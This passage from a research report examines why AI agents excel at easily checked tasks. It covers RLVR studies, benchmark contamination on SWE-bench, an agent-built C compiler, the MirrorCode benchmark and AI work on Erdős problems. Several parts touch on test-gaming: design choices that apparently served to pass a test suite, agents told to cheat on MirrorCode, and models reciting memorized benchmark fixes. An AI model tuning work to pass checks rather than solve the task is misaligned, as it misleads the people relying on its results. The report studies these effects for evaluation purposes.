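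A good checker doesn't guarantee that practice will help, though. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 exercises in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with a program that marks the answers. Training on 1,200 worked examples brought a model's score on the harder exercises to 0.785. Without the examples, fifteen rounds of practice with the checker moved the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. When a model did 60 rounds of practice after training on the examples, the practice brought no detectable gain on familiar kinds of exercise and a gain of a third of a point, out of 100, on unfamiliar ones. These were very short runs, but they show that examples can sometimes produce most of the improvement that people credit to the checker.

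### Does practice with a checker create new abilities?

RLVR might only make a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the expected pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

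Researchers compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the base models they were trained from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts.

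An invented example shows how both can happen. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

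A model can reach the right number by luck, despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems checked. They also found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its base model, even when both had many attempts.

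On this account, training with a checker makes the model give a good answer on its first try that it could already have found through repeated attempts with a checker. The training doesn't enable it to solve anything new. If correct, this account would strongly support the premise that quick checks raise success without general problem-solving.

Later work has qualified this finding without overturning it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the decline on training for too long. If a model has a one-in-eight chance on a problem, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it does keep narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. In their run, passes 5 to 20 through the practice problems raised single-attempt success only from 37.3%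 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more went the other way. When they trained only on problems with no successes so far, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (This requires a training rule that penalizes wrong attempts even when all of them fail, unlike the comparison with the group average described above.)

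*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the reverse order, with narrowing first and expansion later if training continues long enough. The difference probably comes from the set-ups, because the effect clearly varies with the task. Cheng and colleagues most often found the same result as Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, practice on mathematics raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per problem (2.66 on average, against 3.24), yet 12.7% of its solutions followed a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since 16 attempts is a small sample.

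The clearest case of a new procedure comes from an artificial task in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. They then had it shorten long strings to a single letter and rewarded it only for ending on the right one. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more space than the network was allowed. Before the reward training, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". The result also held for an existing language model that simplified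 logic circuits. Its shortcuts carried over to new variable names and to one pattern it had never needed in training.

Whether this works seems to depend on what the model already knew. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that practice extended a model's ability to chain sub-problems from two to as many as five, but only if it had first seen examples of two-part chains. Without them, practice brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found real gains only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but not out of reach. When Cai and colleagues added a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems just beyond the model's reach, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary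 RLVR lowered it by half a point. But in that case the teacher supplied the missing ideas, and the checker only helped the model use them reliably.

Results for released models look more like the original finding than like the exceptions. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Under a tight length limit, most of the change came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With a looser limit, the gain was mainly in reliability. Problems that the trained model could solve but the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting the base model's answer with a cue as short as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from training.

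Practice with a checker mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and sometimes leads it to combine existing skills into new procedures. Even the new procedures were for problems much like those in training. This supports the report's premise, but all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion adjustable numbers and, in most cases, fairly short training. The leading models of 2026 have had far more practice on a far wider range of tasks, and their developers have published little evidence on whether the same is true of them.

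### What repeated attempts can do

The case is simpler at run time, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, and a perfect checker tells it when it has succeeded. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

An agent that fails 49 times out of 50 will still solve the problem 87% of the time if it can make 100 independent attempts and check each one. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell this agent from one that solves such problems easily.

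Checks help even more with long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job only $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of the time. If the agent can check each step and try it up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. The job then succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Without checks, the agent has an even chance of completing a job of about 34 steps. With checks and three tries at each step, it has an even chance of completing one of about 87,000 steps. A time horizon measured on jobs with frequent checks can therefore be thousands of times longer than one measured on jobs without them, even though the agent is no better at any single step.

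General ability still matters, because the AI needs it to reach even the 2% success rate. Yue and colleagues note that picking text at random would eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of attempts. Checking repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one, but it helps very little when the chance is one in a trillion.

### When the checker makes mistakes

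Few checkers are perfect. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the agent still has a 2% chance of being right on each attempt. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The checker accepts all 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29%, are right. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the same share of them will be wrong.

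The same checker would be adequate for an easier problem. If the agent were right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers would be correct. To get the same result at the 2% rate, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in a thousand. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers, which is a reason to treat a formal proof differently from a program that has passed its tests. A proof-checking program almost never accepts an invalid proof, whereas tests can miss many errors. METR has found that many code changes that pass one popular benchmark's tests would not be good enough to merge into the real project, as *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions.

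A flawed checker does less harm in long jobs, because most steps are already right before they are checked. If the checker for each of the 100 steps accepts 5% of wrong steps, the job still succeeds about 90% of the time. Ordinary programming fits this pattern, because agents get most small steps right and the tests catch most of the errors.

### When attempts fail together

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Real attempts come from the same model and often repeat the same misunderstanding. Suppose the 2% is an average over many problems, and the agent solves a tenth of them 20% of the time and the rest never. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 10% of them, not 87%.

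Long jobs have the same weakness. Suppose three-quarters of the errors at each step are random slips and the rest are mistakes the agent repeats on every try. With three tries per step, the 100-step job then succeeds about 61% of the time instead of 99.9%.

Some evidence suggests that agents fail more often because they get stuck on particular tasks than because of random mistakes. Sagtani and Garg found that the errors their model still made after learning from examples were mostly the same in every attempt. A footnote in the Redwood Research post attributes most of an agent's failure rate to differences between tasks rather than random failure on any given task. If each step carried the same small risk on every job, the 50% horizon would be only about 6.6 times as long as the 90% horizon. Greenblatt's forecast for easily checked software implies a much bigger ratio, with horizons of years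 to decades at 50% and hours or days at 90%. This fits the idea that agents can do most of some huge jobs with constant checking but get permanently stuck on others, including some small ones.

An agent can vary its attempts by changing its approach, asking a different model or using the error messages from the last failure. A check that shows what went wrong is more useful than one that shows only that the attempt failed, because the agent can then try to correct the mistake instead of guessing again.

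### Large software projects

In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas as on METR's suite. He thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible, and had originally expected about 4. He based the estimate on his own trials and a few demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

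His explanation is that the agent writes a set of tests and then keeps improving its program against them. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they do lasting damage. In two trials on projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and which measures to use.

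A trial in AI research went less well, although its result was also quick to check. The agent had to improve something that people had already optimized heavily, and Greenblatt judged that it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. He named poor judgment as the biggest obstacle in the safety research he was trying to automate. Agents made questionable choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't. He believes that judgment is improving much more slowly than the general ability to carry out tasks.

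The factor of 20 can't be attributed to checks alone, because published work also describes the methods for all of these tasks. He found agents especially good at replacing an existing program, a job that has both advantages.

Greenblatt nevertheless took these results as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. The agents had done things he thought were still some way off, and he saw this as a sign of more general ability. He also expects progress on such tasks to speed up, because an agent that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can work on a job of almost any length. Excellent performance on checkable tasks could also accelerate AI research, even though most of that research involves expensive experiments or judgment. Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues that popular charts exaggerate progress, citing a gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. The two can agree that agents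 are much better at checkable work, but they differ over how much that work matters and how soon agents will do as well at other work.

### Why some tasks lack a quick check

"Hard to check" covers several different problems, and some will be easier to overcome than others.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| It is expensive | Does a new training method work on the largest models? | More money, or a good small-scale test |
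| It is slow | Was a company's strategy sound? | Waiting, or scoring its predictions as they come due |
| It covers every possible case | Is a program free of security holes? | A formal proof, or a simpler program |
| People disagree about the standard | Is a poem beautiful? | Human judges, if their taste is what counts |
| Current attempts are too poor to compare | Could a 2023 model reproduce a research result? | Partial credit, or better models |

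The main distinction in *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) is between tasks that are expensive to verify and tasks with no objective standard, such as judging a painting. The paper excludes the second group from the verification problem. An expensive check still gives a true answer, so a developer with enough money can train on it. When people disagree about what is good, a developer who spends more only gets more opinions. A model trained on those opinions learns to please the judges, which may not be the same as doing good work.

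Expensive checks also make good judgment about what to try more important. Suppose a laboratory can afford only five large experiments. A researcher whose ideas each have a 2% chance of working will find one that works about 10% of the time, while a researcher whose ideas each have a 20% chance will succeed about 67% of the time. With a thousand cheap experiments, both would almost certainly succeed. Greenblatt thinks that, at the current rate of progress, agents are at least several years from matching top experts in this kind of judgment.

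Claims about every case are also hard to check. Someone who finds a security hole in a program can usually demonstrate it in minutes, but showing that there are no holes means ruling out every possible attack. An agent can therefore get quick confirmation when it breaks into a system, but not when it secures one. A developer can sometimes avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs simple enough to prove safe, though this limits what the programs can do.

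The last row of the table comes from an experiment in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. The experiment tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce a study in which two programs argue over what a partly hidden image shows, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker could hardly have distinguished between them. This was a single task, so it can't establish a general rule.

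### A search for the cause in METR's data

If quick checks explain why agents are so uneven, agents in METR's results should beat their usual performance on tasks they can easily check. One analyst looked for this pattern in METR's time-horizon data and found very little sign of it. The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and judge the task on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily work out its own score, whether it could improve in small steps, and whether the task resembled typical training material. For four leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, the analyst then compared the actual success rate on each task with the rate the time-horizon curve predicted from how long the task takes people.

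The analyst had named three properties in advance as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's category that was not limited to software. All three had small, uncertain effects, and one effect was the opposite of what the analyst expected.

This is only weak evidence against any simple version of the explanation. METR's suite consists of software tasks with automatic scorers, so it leaves out the work on which agents are supposed to be weakest. Because the tasks differ so little in how easily they can be checked, an effect of checks would be hard to see. The analyst also lists many sources of noise that could have hidden a real pattern, including rough yes-or-no ratings and imperfect estimates of human working time, and still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

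Only one property in the wider set reached statistical significance in the expected direction, and it did so barely, on one of three measures. That property was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, which concerns precedent rather than checking.

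## How published work helps an AI agent

Published work can help an agent in at least five ways. Software is a good field for telling these ways apart because programmers publish so much of their code, tests and documentation.

1. The training data contained the task and its answer. An agent that has to fix a bug may have read the fix that the project's own programmers published years earlier.
2. The training data contained a close match. The agent may have read release notes that describe the fix, but not the fix itself.
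3. Textbooks and articles describe the method. Students learn from them how to build a compiler, a program that turns the code people write into instructions a processor can run.
4. The agent finds the answer online while it works. With a web browser, it could download the current version of the project, which no longer has the bug.
5. Existing tests and programs serve as the checker. An agent that is writing a new compiler can run the same file through an old one and compare the results.

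An agent that has read the fix, or can download it, has little left to work out, while one that knows only the textbook method is in much the same position as a human expert. Published work helps in a different way when the agent uses an old compiler to check a new one, because the agent doesn't need to recall anything about how the old compiler works. The old compiler makes the new one quick to check, so a success that seems to come from knowing earlier work may come from the check.

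### Bug fixes that models had already read

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether agents can repair software. Its tasks come from the public history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, someone had reported a problem, and a programmer had then submitted a change to the code, called a pull request, together with tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent gets the original report and the code from before the change, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has solved the problem. Others already pass and must keep passing, to check that the agent has not broken anything else.

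OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from the original 2023 version of SWE-bench, with three people on each task, and discarded 68.3% for vague descriptions, tests that might reject correct fixes, or other faults. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Fewer than a tenth of these would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

Both the bugs and the fixes were on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data, so contamination was likely from the start. OpenAI warned about it when it released the benchmark in August 2024. Its model GPT-4o then solved 33.2% of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its models' results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers and that many of the tasks they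 still failed were unfair.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models to find out whether they had memorized answers. GPT-5 could see each task and its official fix, and it had 15 turns to find a prompt that made the other model reveal details the prompt didn't contain. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't give too much away. All three models revealed such details. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the official fix had added when given a task's identification number and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that the fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from the identification number alone.

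A model that can recite a fix under this kind of questioning might still solve the task without relying on it. Stronger evidence that models rely on recalled fixes comes from tasks that hardly anyone could solve without inside knowledge. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

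GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This looks more like recall of Django's release notes than of the fix itself. A programmer who followed Django closely might also have known about the parameter, but an equally good programmer who didn't know about it would probably have failed the task.

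Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. When leading models score so close together, what they remember can matter as much as how well they program. However, OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from recall. A model may also sometimes guess the expected name by following the conventions of the surrounding code.

The flawed tests also lower scores. If no model could pass the 82 or so flawed tasks in the audit without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 83.6%. A model that scored 95% would then have passed some of the flawed tasks from memory.

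OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which also draws on the history of real projects but has longer tasks. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorized answers there than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. The best score on the 731 public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memorized fixes are unlikely to explain most of that rise, although newer models may have memorized more than the ones OpenAI tested.

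However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests miss incomplete fixes. Human reviewers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others, as in the older benchmark, require details that the task doesn't state, so a model that passes them must have guessed or remembered those details.

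An agent that hasn't memorized an answer may still be able to look it up. This is fine for someone who just wants working software, and a sensible programmer would also search for an existing fix before writing a new one. In a test, however, looking up the answer hides whether the agent could have solved the problem by itself. Testers can prevent this by disconnecting the agent from the internet, but the agent may still draw on what the model read in training.

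### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Compilers for the programming language C are among the best-documented large programs. Universities teach students to build small ones, and the source code of the two leading compilers, GCC and Clang, is public. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (early 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a new C compiler with no internet access.

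Each agent ran in a loop. It picked a piece of work and wrote a small file that stopped the other agents from taking the same piece. Then it made its changes, merged them with everyone else's and started again in a new session with no memory of the previous one. No agent was in charge. Carlini told them to keep detailed notes on their progress, so that each new session could find out what had been done and what was left.

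In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working Linux for three processor families, as well as widely used programs such as the databases SQLite and Postgres. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He thought the checker had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem", and he looked for high-quality test suites that other people had written. Near the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic tests to block such changes.

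Linux was harder to test because compiling its kernel, the core of the system, was one enormous task. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure, but on the kernel all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, it had compiled one of them incorrectly, and switching some of them to GCC narrowed the search. Halving the number of files that could be at fault each time would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten rounds. Because the random selections differed, the agents could also look for different bugs at the same time.

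Nobody had to read GCC's source code for this. It was enough to have a compiler that was known to work.

The new compiler still depended on GCC for some jobs. An ordinary PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The new compiler's version of that code was over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step. The agents had begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but both were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all its optimizations on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all of its optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to overcome several of these limits but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

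### How original was the compiler?

Chris Lattner, the engineer who built Clang, read the compiler's code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and found a textbook design. The agents had settled on the basic structure in their first major change, and they used many of the same internal concepts as LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, sometimes under the same names. Lattner concluded that Claude had in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." He did not object to the borrowing, since he had learned from GCC when he built Clang. He was impressed that the agents had kept a large system coherent, whereas earlier AI tools could write only functions and other small pieces. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

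Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents were offline. Programmers normally use that term when the people writing the new program have never seen the old one. But the agents' model had almost certainly read existing compilers in training, and Lattner mentions observers who found parts that closely resembled existing code, including standard header files. So for parts of the compiler, the model had probably read a near match as well as the textbook methods.

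Lattner also thought that some of the design choices served to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. A test on random programs at first suggested that he was right. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes the random C program generators Csmith and YARPGen, had seen a report that the new compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Those failure rates are very high for a compiler that passes 99% of its usual tests.

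Regehr then ran YARPGen himself, shortened each program that exposed an error, and gave it to a different agent, OpenAI's Codex. He offered no guidance apart from these examples and two good compilers to compare with. After 11 repairs, a night of about 200,000 YARPGen programs turned up no errors, and neither did a second night with about 200,000 from Csmith. If a compiler fails on a share $p$ of random programs, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without an error is

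$$(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 200{,}000$, this falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1.5 in 100,000. The failure rate on Csmith's programs had therefore dropped from about one in seven to almost zero, even though Codex had never worked on a failure that Csmith found.

Regehr pointed out that the agents could easily have specialized the compiler so thoroughly for its original tests that no short list of repairs could fix it. The design turned out to be sounder than the first random tests suggested, at least for the part of C that the two tools cover. But Regehr thought that engineers who work on production compilers wouldn't find the compiler useful even as a prototype. Its bugs were the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard carefully. He also noted that Codex had plenty of C compilers in its own training data, so the repairs had precedent too.

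### Rebuilding programs without their source code

The compiler was a single project, and its author kept improving the tests while the agents worked. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 projects and fixed rules. In each, the agent must rebuild an existing program, such as a cryptography tool or an interpreter for a programming language. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input and see the output. It can't read the original source code or use the internet.

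Agents had more help when they moved Bun to Rust than they do in MirrorCode, because they could work from the old source code. According to Epoch AI, an agent in MirrorCode has to devise a structure for the whole program and can't just translate it piece by piece.

The new program passes only if its output exactly matches the original's in every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Agents never see about a third of the tests, so they can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table and looking them up, like a small version of Block's conversation machine. Epoch AI also runs the tests in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't submit a few lines of code that call it. When the testers told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

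One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed one on an obscure way of editing dates, so they don't count as solved under the strict rule. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

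In the results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run, and four more had a best run above 99%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives a lower figure, 56%, for Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and adds that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 68% counts a program as solved if any run succeeded, whereas the 56% is one model's success rate. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

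MirrorCode withheld the source code from the agents during the test, but most of it was already public when developers trained the models. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild some they apparently had. It concluded that memorization did not dominate the results but might have contributed to them, and it expects agents to do about as well on code they have never seen.

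It would be a mistake to read these cases as a measurement of how much memory helps.

 

The best-known programs may also be among the largest, in which case an agent could remember much of one and still fail because of its size. Agents on the public leaderboard also can't just reproduce the original text, because they have to write most programs in both Go and Ada, a language with much less published code. This safeguard would be fairly weak if, as Regehr thinks, current models are very good at carrying ideas from one language to another.

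Agents also have two kinds of help in MirrorCode. Books and websites describe how to write an interpreter or a compression tool, and in every task agents can check their work against the original program. A high score is therefore good evidence that agents can build large programs from known methods when they have a perfect example to compare with. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would do without that example.

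### Projects with no solution online

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that agents have completed some tasks that would take people months or years and that had no solutions on the internet. In one of his trials, agents wrote a program to compete with a large commercial one whose source code is secret. Their version seemed to beat or nearly beat the commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The agents could not have taken the answer from memorized code or a web search unless someone had published a very similar program.

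This is strong evidence against the view that agents succeed at large projects only because they have seen the answers. However, Greenblatt chose not to name the projects, so others can't check how close the nearest published program was. Agents could also have drawn on general knowledge of how to build such software.

He finds that agents struggle more with software that has complicated algorithms or many processes running at once, which is much harder to build through a series of small improvements. Computer scientists have written an enormous amount about both subjects, so if documented methods were the main reason for agents' success, agents should do well in these areas. Their difficulty suggests that being able to work in small, testable steps matters more, although this is only one user's experience.

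### What precedent does not explain

Carlini had tried the compiler project on earlier Claude models. The first versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Compiler textbooks and GCC's source code were available throughout, so something other than the amount of published work clearly limited the earlier models. Newer models may have learned more from the same material, and Carlini's tests may have improved too.

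The amount of text the agents wrote also suggests that they weren't reciting a compiler from memory, which would have required far less. Opus 4.6 generated 140 million fragments of text for a program of 100,000 lines, or 1,400 per line. A line of code usually takes about ten or fifteen, so the agents wrote roughly a hundred times as much text as the finished compiler contains. Some of this was surely waste, since every session had to start by working out what the others had done. The rest must have gone into reasoning, running tests, and writing code that later changes replaced.

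Human programmers also find that a documented method leaves most of the work to do. Regehr quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on software to read and analyse C programs and was still fixing bugs a year later. Necula had underestimated how many obscure features C has, especially in the programs people really write. Published work describes the parts of a compiler and how they fit together, but a programmer still has to find the mistake in a new compiler that makes one file in the Linux kernel misbehave.

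Earlier published work thus explains the compiler's design well, along with the supply of tests and reference programs that exposed its errors. It is a poor explanation for how the agents could keep a large program consistent over thousands of sessions and trace failures to their causes. Those abilities are more general than knowledge of compilers, because programmers need them for almost any large project.

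Codex also depended heavily on quick checks. It had a short failing example for each of its 11 repairs and two reliable compilers to compare with. Regehr once accidentally gave it a bad example, a program whose behaviour the C standard doesn't define. Codex went badly wrong, and Regehr had to notice this and throw the work away. Lattner expects the same dependence to hold agents back when they have to invent a new way of structuring software, since nobody can write tests for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

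## New mathematics, where answers can be checked but not looked up

When an agent writes a large program, it is hard to tell whether quick checks or precedent helped it more, because it usually has both. Open problems in mathematics make it easier to tell, because a computer can check a finished proof but nobody has published one for the agent to copy. However, mathematicians sometimes list a problem as open because they have forgotten that someone solved it.

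### Solutions that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. As The Decoder explained, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

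The mathematicians behind the searches had described them more carefully. Scientific American reports that Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems into ChatGPT while checking the literature and got back a reference. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. This is retrieval, but a valuable kind. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists "deep literature search" among the model's strengths, because the model can recognize a result by its ideas even when another field words it differently.

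The same mistake kept happening. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user found Erdős's own solution in a 1977 paper, according to *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Another problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved that winter had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). A proof-checking program can't catch this mistake because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

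### The record on Erdős problems

By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved. Scientific American took that figure from a web page started by the mathematician Terence Tao, and attributed most of the help to literature search. Some solutions were original. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. Liu says the problem is minor and was solved with known methods. Barreto and Price had also noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made problems sound easier than they were.

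Such reports are hard to combine into an overall picture. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how far earlier publications had contaminated the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this contamination as a scale. At one end, the literature already contains the solution, while towards the other end, the solver applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as real research. Bloom thinks that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved by August 2026 were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a well-known technique. He named three clear exceptions, all famous problems in their fields.

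Three trials did report their failures. Google DeepMind ran the first two, and Epoch AI ran the third with Bloom.

| Trial | Problems tried | New solutions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 700 listed as open | 4, plus 9 old solutions in the literature |
| May 2026 | 353 that people had already written in formal logic | 9 |
| September 2026 | 68 that Bloom chose as difficult and important | 2 |

The count for May somewhat overstates what the agent solved. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solved statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously settled.

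Epoch AI's trial had the strictest rules. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

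Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts, including the original run, cost over $220,000. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. This fits the pattern from software, where agents fail more from getting stuck on particular tasks than from random slips.

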